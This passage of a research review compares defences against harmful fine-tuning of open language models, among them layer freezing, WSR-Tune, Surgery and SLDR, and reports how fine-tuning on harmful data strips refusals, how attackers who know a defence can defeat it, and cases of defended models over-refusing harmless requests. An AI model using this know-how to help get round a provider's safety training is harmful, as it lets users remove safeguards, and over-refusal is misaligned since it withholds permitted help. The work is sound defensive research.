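Location still made some difference. Unsafe answers became less common in all six models, most of all in OLMo-2-13B, while freezing the same number of layers at the other end of the network had almost no effect on them. Many of the new safe answers were not standard refusals. In one, the model repeated a request to write a data-stealing program and added that this was "highly illegal and unethical". Under a harmful score, that answer would count as a success for the defence, so freezing looks better on the measure that most papers in this field use.

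The attack needed very few trainable layers. Training only the bottom four lowered refusal rates to between 0% and 32% across the six models. Training only the top layer lowered the rate to 13% or less in four models, though their answers were then often harmless. The other two, both OLMo models, still refused at least 66% of requests.

### Published safety layers

The transition depth may be the wrong place to defend, so Lee and colleagues also tested safely partial-parameter fine-tuning (SPPFT), which Shen Li's team published in 2025. SPPFT finds a band of middle layers whose hidden states distinguish normal from malicious prompts, and freezes that band during full fine-tuning. Li's team had tested it on ordinary instructions and on backdoor data, where it largely preserved refusal.

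The retest fine-tuned the four models for which Li's team had published layers on 100 plainly harmful examples, with those layers frozen. Refusal rates fell from above 92% to between 0% and 19%. Freezing an equally wide band higher in the network gave about the same results. The retest shows that SPPFT's original findings do not extend to a customer who uploads harmful examples. It does not contradict those findings, since benign data may create much less pressure to bypass the frozen layers.

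The study used only one source of harmful data and at most 100 harmful examples. Llama was the only model in which the team mapped how the transition moves with several frozen boundaries. But the main result held in all six models and, in Llama, under full fine-tuning as well as LoRA. A repair applied to the weights after fine-tuning worked across several models but failed against an attacker who had planned for it.

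### Where freezing helps

Freezing layers can work well when a model is fine-tuned on only a few harmful examples. After five examples, Llama-3.1-8B refused 91% to 96% of harmful requests with its lower 18 layers frozen, and at most 5% without freezing. The protection held at ten examples but had collapsed by 25. At 25 examples, OLMo-2-7B kept nearly all its refusals, while Tulu and Qwen kept only some.

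The researchers also mixed harmful examples into 100 examples of an ordinary task, which is closer to what a fine-tuning service would receive:

| Harmful share | Llama refusals, no freezing | Llama refusals, lower 18 layers frozen |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0–10% | 74–92% |
| 15% | 0–2% | 8–14% |
| 35% | 0–2% | 0–4% |

The frozen model still learned most of the task. Lee and colleagues conclude that freezing can protect a customer whose data is accidentally a few per cent harmful, but cannot stop someone who chooses how much harmful data to include. Because every mixture had 100 examples, the experiment cannot separate the effect of the share of harmful data from that of the number of harmful examples. If the number matters more, a customer with 1,000 examples could exceed the limit even if only 2% or 3% of them were harmful.

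So the location was useful even though it did not support a robust defence. A possible explanation, based on the toy model, is that a weak attack may end before b has fallen far enough to make up for the frozen a.

### Freezing weights in different coordinates

Freezing whole layers may be too coarse. Kim and colleagues froze individual weights that strongly affected the loss on refusals, then fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama-2-7B on benign customer data. The average attack success rate across direct requests and jailbreaks was 53.8% with nothing frozen, 34.0% with 10% of the weights frozen, 21.4% with 30% and 18.4% with 50%. Even with half the weights frozen, the model lost some of its safety.

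Their explanation is that a safety-relevant response usually depends on combinations of weights, so freezing some weights individually leaves the combination free to change. Their method, WSR-Tune, changes the coordinates first. It records the inputs that each weight matrix W receives on harmful prompts with refusals, and finds the main directions of those inputs. With these directions as the columns of a matrix U, it rewrites the weights as

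W̃ = WU

It then freezes the entries of W̃ that matter most for refusals and trains the rest.

Suppose one row of W is (3, 4), and the inputs on harmful prompts all lie along u₁ = (0.6, 0.8). The response to u₁ is 3 × 0.6 + 4 × 0.8 = 5. If a provider freezes only the 4 and training changes the 3 to −2, the response drops to 2. In the new coordinates, whose axes are u₁ and u₂ = (0.8, −0.6), the row is (5, 0). Freezing the 5 keeps the response to u₁ at 5, however training changes the other entry. If training raises that entry from 0 to 5, the row in the original coordinates becomes (7, 1), and the response is still 7 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 5.

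WSR-Tune lowered attack success to 14.7% with a tenth of the entries frozen, a better result than freezing half the weights in ordinary coordinates. Its advantage was much smaller on Llama-2-7B-Chat, where attack success was 20.8% with no defence, 9.2% with important weights frozen in ordinary coordinates, and 6.9% with WSR-Tune.

The 2.3-point gain from changing coordinates may be partly noise. In another test, Kim and colleagues shuffled the order of each matrix's outputs and flipped some of their signs. This should not affect which weights the method freezes or how the others train, but attack success still rose by 1.5 points, from 6.9% to 8.4%.

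WSR-Tune does not supply the missing premise either. It keeps a matrix's outputs fixed for certain inputs, but training can still change the earlier layers that produce those inputs or the later layers that use the outputs. Because the customer data in these experiments was benign, the training objective did not directly reward bypassing the constraint in this way. Running WSR-Tune on the harmful mixtures that defeated layer freezing would be a much harder test.

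### How far the problem extends to Surgery

Unlike these methods, Surgery freezes no parameters and penalises every head in every layer, so an attack cannot avoid the penalty by targeting a different head or a later layer.

The customer also has less power than many attackers in this literature, since the provider chooses the loss and runs the training. However, a customer who can only upload data could still get around frozen layers without knowing that any were frozen. The attack in the freezing experiments used ordinary harmful examples and an ordinary loss, and gradient descent moved the damage to the layers that could still change.

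The redundancy argument from *Safety Anchor* suggests that the corresponding way around Surgery's constraint would be through the value, output and MLP weights. The LoRA attacks on frozen models changed only attention matrices, but Surgery's full fine-tuning can also change the MLP weights, so the optimiser has more ways to avoid the constraint.

The freezing results weaken the argument for Surgery more than the method itself. Even if the sign of sink divergence correctly identified the heads that learn harmful behaviour, the model might still learn that behaviour elsewhere once those heads were suppressed. The HarmfulDiSP results also suggest that Surgery could work even if the sign did not identify any such heads.

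### Five checks applied to Surgery

Lee and colleagues propose five checks for a defence based on where a behaviour is located. Surgery partly meets two, and the other three are untested.

They recommend telling the attacker about the defence, which Liu and colleagues did not do. For a hosted service, the relevant attacker is a customer who designs the data with the method in mind. Since the code and the test models are public, that customer could try many datasets on a private copy and upload the one whose effect the penalty reduces least.

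Researchers should also report the range of attacks over which a defence works. Liu and colleagues tested Surgery against 50 to 250 harmful examples. Its harmful score stayed between 8.3 and 9.7, and they did not find the number at which it fails. This range is also less demanding than it looks. In the freezing study, five harmful examples in a set of 100 left undefended Llama-3.1-8B giving unsafe answers to 78% to 94% of prompts. In Surgery's default test, 100 in a set of 1,000 left the undefended model with a harmful score of only 27.6. The judges, prompts and training settings differ, but the number of harmful examples is clearly a poor measure of an attack's strength.

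The third check is to score the defended model on harmless prompts. In one of the team's experiments, adding the refusal direction back into an attacked Qwen model restored refusal to 98%, but the model then also refused 66% of plainly harmless requests, compared with none before the attack. Surgery has not been tested this way. A model defended with it refused to explain a shoelace prank, which is a reason to run the test.

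Another check is to compare the defence with a control of similar strength that ignores the location. The team did this for a repair that projects the weight update onto directions associated with alignment. Shrinking the whole update to the same size worked just as well against their adaptive attacks, so the choice of directions added nothing in those tests.

Shrinking the update probably cannot explain Surgery's results, because it would move the model back towards its starting point, which was probably less safe than the model Surgery produced. HarmfulDiSP is a closer comparison, but Surgery was clearly safer than it only on Gemma, so the result is mixed. The random-sign version of Surgery described earlier would be a cleaner control.

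Finally, the provider needs a way to detect when the defence has failed. Lee and colleagues built a detector for failures of their weight repair, based on the shape of the weight update, and calibrated it on 75 benign fine-tunes. It caught only 3 of 14 failures. Most of the 11 it missed came from ordinary harmful fine-tuning, not from attacks designed to avoid the repair.

Sink divergence is an obvious candidate for a warning signal in Surgery, since the provider already computes it at every step, but nobody has shown that it works as one. If fine-tuning gets around the penalty, sink divergence could stay negative while the model becomes harmful. Liu and colleagues could easily check this in settings where Surgery is known to do badly, such as the highest learning rate on Llama or λ = 500 on Qwen. If sink divergence were still negative for most heads after those runs, it would be no use as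 a warning, and the provider would have to test the model's answers directly.

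## What counts as preserving safe behaviour

In the freezing experiments, the defended models stopped refusing almost as completely as the undefended ones, but they gave fewer unsafe answers. Whether freezing preserved their safe behaviour therefore depends on the measure. A defence could try to preserve any of four things:

- **Explicit refusal.** The model openly declines harmful requests.
- **Safe content.** The answer contains nothing unsafe, whether or not the model declines.
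- **Willingness to help.** The model still answers harmless requests that sound dangerous.
- **Task skill.** The model learns the customer's task and keeps its general abilities.

Mechanistic research, such as the work on refusal directions and safety heads, mostly measures refusal, whereas the harmful score in Surgery's experiments measures unsafe content.

These made-up answers would get different results from different tests:

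| Request | Answer | Refusal phrase | Safe content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick a neighbour's lock | "I can't recommend this, but start with a tension wrench..." | Yes | No |
| Pick a neighbour's lock | "Lock lock lock lock" | No | Yes |
| Bully a classmate | "Try talking to them instead." | No | Yes |
| Kill a frozen computer process | "It's important to save your work. Then open..." | On some lists | Yes |

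The repeated word is safe only because it is useless. The answer about the frozen process is helpful, but some keyword tests would count it as a refusal.

### Refusal phrases and safety classifiers

Lee and colleagues scored 91,090 answers to harmful prompts both by searching the first 400 characters for a standard refusal phrase and by using the classifier Llama Guard. The results differed for 9,653 answers, or about 11%. Llama Guard rated 8,917 of these safe even though they contained no standard refusal phrase, and rated the other 736 unsafe even though they contained one.

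One model, when asked to teach people how to harass others online, replied, "No, it's best to be respectful and kind when interacting with others online." This is a good response, but the phrase test does not count it as safe.

The disagreements were concentrated in the experiments with frozen layers, where 535 of 1,800 answers were safe but had no refusal phrase, compared with 131 without freezing. Two-thirds of the 535 included a legal or ethical warning. A provider might be satisfied with those answers, but they do not show that the original refusal behaviour survived.

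### One test in two papers

Liu and colleagues and *SLDR*, the October 2026 defence paper mentioned earlier, both fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct on 1,000 examples from SST2, the film-review task. In both cases, a tenth of the data was harmful and the test prompts came from BeaverTails. The last three rows give harmful scores, with accuracy in brackets:

| | Liu and colleagues | *SLDR* |
|---|---|---|
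| Weights trained | All | LoRA on Q, K and V |
| Learning rate | 5e-6 | 1e-5 |
| Epochs | 5 | 20 |
| Judge | BeaverTails classifier | Llama-Guard-3-8B |
| Source of harmful examples | RepNoise-Refusal | BeaverTails |
| No defence | 34.2 (94.5%) | 5.4 (92.8%) |
| Lisa | 18.7 (95.0%) | 0.9 (73.7%) |
| DSS | 18.9 (95.1%) | 0.5 (87.5%) |

The undefended model in *SLDR* has a lower harmful score than the model Liu's team protected with Surgery, which scored 9.4.

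The judge probably explains part of the gap. Llama 3 scored about 15 in Liu's experiments even when fine-tuning had barely changed it, while the original Llama 3.1 scored only 1.5 in *SLDR*. The models are slightly different, and the teams may have generated answers differently, but the BeaverTails classifier seems to label many more ordinary answers as unsafe.

The training method may matter even more. *SLDR* also tests full fine-tuning on Llama 3.1 with the same judge. The harmful score of BDS, a defence that gives less weight to training examples it rates as unsafe, rose from 1.6 with LoRA to 47.7 with full fine-tuning. The score of One-shot FT, which repairs a model with a single safety example, rose from 3.9 to 51.1. These differences are larger than the gap between the two papers, though *SLDR* does not give the undefended score under full fine-tuning.

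LoRA is not always this mild. *SLDR*'s undefended Llama 3.1 scored only 36.7 after 20 epochs on 1,000 examples, all harmful. In Lee's experiments, LoRA training on 100 harmful examples for three epochs made the same model give unsafe answers to 94% to 98% of prompts, again according to Llama Guard. Lee's team used different test prompts, which may explain some of the difference. They also used a learning rate 20 times as high and a larger LoRA scaling factor, which multiplies the adapter's output (2, compared with 0.125 in *SLDR*).

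Lisa's low harmful score in *SLDR* is less impressive given the model's low accuracy. The original Llama 3.1 model classified 70.6% of the film reviews correctly. Ordinary fine-tuning raised this to 92.4%, but fine-tuning with Lisa raised it only to 74.5%. Lisa's harmful score was 1.9, close to the original model's 1.5. Lisa kept the model safe in this test largely by preventing it from learning the task. In Liu's experiments, the model learned the task fully with Lisa but was much less safe. The teams may also have used different settings for Lisa.

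Harmful scores, and reductions in them, are therefore not comparable between the two papers. Lisa lowered the score by 15.5 points (45%) in Liu's test and by 4.5 points (83%) in *SLDR*'s. *SLDR*'s score of 0.2 on this task also does not show that it is a better defence than Surgery. Comparisons within one paper are safer, provided the defended models learned the task about equally well.

Scores from the same training recipe may not be comparable if the judges differ. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) also uses 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful, with *SLDR*'s learning rate and number of epochs, but its judge is BeaverDam-7B, the classifier that accompanies BeaverTails.

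### How SLDR repairs a model

SLDR is a post-fine-tuning defence. It first measures how each layer of the aligned model affects refusal, using harmless requests with dangerous-sounding words, such as "kill time". For each layer, the researchers scale its attention and MLP weights up and down by a fraction α, set to 0.1 or 0.2, and count the refusals. The layer's score is

κ = max over α of (refusals when scaled up − refusals when scaled down) / α

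If scaling a layer up by 10% produces 60 refusals and scaling it down by 10% produces 40, the score for that setting is (60 − 40) / 0.1 = 200. In Llama 3.1, layer 13 scored +200 and layer 12 scored −185, so strengthening these neighbouring layers had opposite effects on refusals.

After the customer fine-tunes the model, SLDR trains a small adapter on the highest- and lowest-scoring layers, using 100 harmful prompts with safe answers. The adapter is active only when a request's hidden state is closer to those of known harmful requests than to those of harmless ones. Film reviews therefore bypass it, which is why SLDR's accuracy matched the undefended model's.

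Choosing the layers by their scores made little difference. On Mistral 7B, SLDR lowered the harmful score from 49.4 to 0.1, while training other layers lowered it to 0.2. On Qwen2.5, the harmful score was 0.2 with the chosen layers and 0.9 with others.

The layer scores also depend on a crude test, which counts as a refusal any answer that contains a phrase such as "sorry", "cannot" or "it's important to". A layer could therefore get a high score because strengthening it makes helpful answers sound more cautious.

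The researchers compared their layer ranking with one based on Surgery's sink divergence. The two rankings shared none of their top five layers and two of their top ten. Two random sets of ten layers out of 32 would share about three, so the overlap is no evidence that the rankings identify the same layers.

*SLDR* also shows how much harmful scores depend on the test prompts. These are the results for Llama 3.1 after fine-tuning on SST2:

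| Defence | BeaverTails | DirectHarm4 | HarmBench | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.4 | 15.8 | 12.5 | 11.0 |
| One-shot FT | 3.9 | 22.5 | 17.5 | 15.5 |
| BDS | 1.6 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 8.3 |
| SLDR | 0.0 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

One-shot FT appears to remove most of the harm on BeaverTails, but it made the model worse on the other three sets. BDS also looks much weaker outside BeaverTails. The safety examples came from an extended version of BeaverTails, so the BeaverTails test may favour defences that learn from them.

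The SLDR model scored 61.5 on harmful prompts translated into Zulu, but the original aligned model scored 66.8, so the weakness was there before fine-tuning. A reader who saw only the SLDR score could easily blame the defence for it.

### Over-refusal

XSTest is a public set of prompts for detecting over-refusal. It includes harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones, along with unsafe questions for contrast. The over-refusal rate is the share of the harmless questions that the model declines.

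Lee's team used the harmless part of XSTest to evaluate a repair that removes the two largest components of each weight update. The table gives average refusal rates over 12 runs on three models:

| Model | AdvBench (harmful) | StrongREJECT (harmful) | XSTest (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 95.5% | 93.8% | 3.5% |
| After the attack | 1.0% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| After the repair | 94.0% | 81.8% | 0.8% |

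The attacked model had a perfect over-refusal score because it refused almost nothing. An over-refusal test is therefore useful only alongside a test on harmful requests. The repair restored most refusals of harmful requests without increasing over-refusal on XSTest.

Few studies of defences in this field test whether the defended model refuses harmless requests. The study of attention-head dropout did and found little change, but Liu and colleagues report no such test for Surgery. Li and colleagues count both refusing harmless requests and failing to refuse harmful ones as damage to alignment. By that standard, harmful scores and task accuracy alone cannot show that a defence preserved alignment.

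*SLDR* tests over-refusal on news articles, which are a poor substitute for XSTest because they are easy to tell apart from harmful requests. The model refused none of the articles at the default threshold, but it refused 14.5% with the threshold set so that every article went through the repair adapter. The adapter itself is therefore overcautious, and the method relies on keeping harmless requests away from it. Harmless questions with dangerous-sounding words would be harder to separate, and *SLDR* uses such questions to choose the layers but does not report how the repaired model answers them.

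The harmful prompts can also be ambiguous. One BeaverTails prompt in *SLDR* is a question about how to cut brake lines, which could come from someone repairing a car. The undefended model explained how to do it safely. *SLDR* counts that answer as harmful and the defended model's refusal as a success. The shoelace prank in *Surgery*'s examples raised the same problem.

### Stronger and more varied attacks

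Several recent studies have retested defences under a wider range of conditions. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) evaluated 21 open models against nine attacks. For each combination of model and attack, they tried 40 training configurations and kept the most harmful one that lowered the model's score by no more than a tenth on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test. They measured harm with StrongREJECT, which rates each answer from 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing it is.

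The limit on lost ability matters because an attack can produce a model that looks harmful but is no longer capable. Without this limit, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%. Even with it, at least one attack raised every model's harmfulness above 0.74.

A higher StrongREJECT score does not always mean fewer refusals, because the score also depends on the quality of the answer. After the attacks, instruction-tuned Llama models refused about as often as their base versions but scored higher, apparently because they wrote better answers.

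Hossain and colleagues also rebuilt seven defences that providers apply before release. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, Booster and three others changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks by no more than 0.04. TAR lowered it from 0.85 to 0.79 on the Llama model. A version of TAR released by its developers looked somewhat more robust, but it scored only 0.18 on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with 0.45 for the undefended model. Some of that loss occurred because the model did not follow the answer format.

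The defences did better against a weaker attack, with at most 64 training steps and 2% harmful data. With tuned settings, Booster lowered Qwen3-8B's harmfulness from 0.56 to 0.07, even after the team searched again for the best attack. On the base version of Llama-3-8B, it lowered harmfulness only from 0.56 to 0.41. None of the tuned defences withstood the full-strength attack. The freezing experiments showed a similar pattern.

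Training for longer can also weaken a defence. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) applied six defences to four open models, then trained each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples for three epochs at each of three learning rates. All 72 defended runs made the model more harmful, although the smallest increase was only 0.022 on StrongREJECT's scale. The comparison with undefended models is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, close to the undefended model's 0.528.

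VAA, which trains a model to withstand changes to its weights, was an exception on Zephyr-7B. The defended model's harmfulness never exceeded 0.069, but its average score on four ability tests was only 0.425 before the attack, compared with 0.664 without the defence. On Qwen3-8B with VAA, harmfulness rose to 0.363 and then fell to 0.241, while the ability score fell from 0.455 to 0.255. Someone who measured only harmfulness could mistake that decline in ability for a recovery in safety.

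Changing the attack can reverse the ranking of two defences. In *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks*, the default attack succeeded on average 55% of the time against Booster and 64% against Vaccine. When the attacker changed the learning rate, these averages rose to 82% against Booster and 68% against Vaccine. Changing the benign part of the data raised average attack success against PATCHER from 21% to 43%. Zloczower and colleagues summarise an earlier study of Representation Noising and TAR, which found that changes to the random seed, the training software or the prompt template could overturn the original conclusions.

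Lee's repair shows how much the attacker's knowledge matters. On Llama-3.1-8B, it restored 99% of the original refusal rate after a standard attack. Training for eight epochs instead of three reduced this to 35%, though the change was not designed to defeat the repair. When an attacker who knew about the repair added a penalty that spread the weight update over more directions, the repair restored nothing. A customer who only uploads data could not add such a penalty.

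Even the length of an attack is hard to compare between studies. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) ranks earlier work by the number of fine-tuning steps, but warns that the studies also differ in models, data, batch sizes and other settings. Hossain and colleagues cite a review that found developers often report resistance to thousands of steps, while outside testers have confirmed resistance to only a few hundred.

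*TamperBench* and *A Few Steps Further* focus on protection that is already in the weights when an attack begins, so neither tests Surgery. A similar test of Surgery could vary the harmful data, the benign task and the settings customers control, then report the worst harmful score among models that learned the task.

### Model size

Most studies of individual attention heads use open models with roughly 7 to 14 billion parameters, and Surgery's test models have 8 to 14 billion. Fine-tuning services also offer larger models, such as Llama 3.3 70B. In a small test, Hossain and colleagues found that harmful fine-tuning still worked on two larger models. Training on only 64 harmful examples raised the StrongREJECT score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct. However, these tests did not examine attention heads. Llama-3-70B has 5,120 heads, five times as many as the 8B version,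 and refusal could be distributed among them quite differently.
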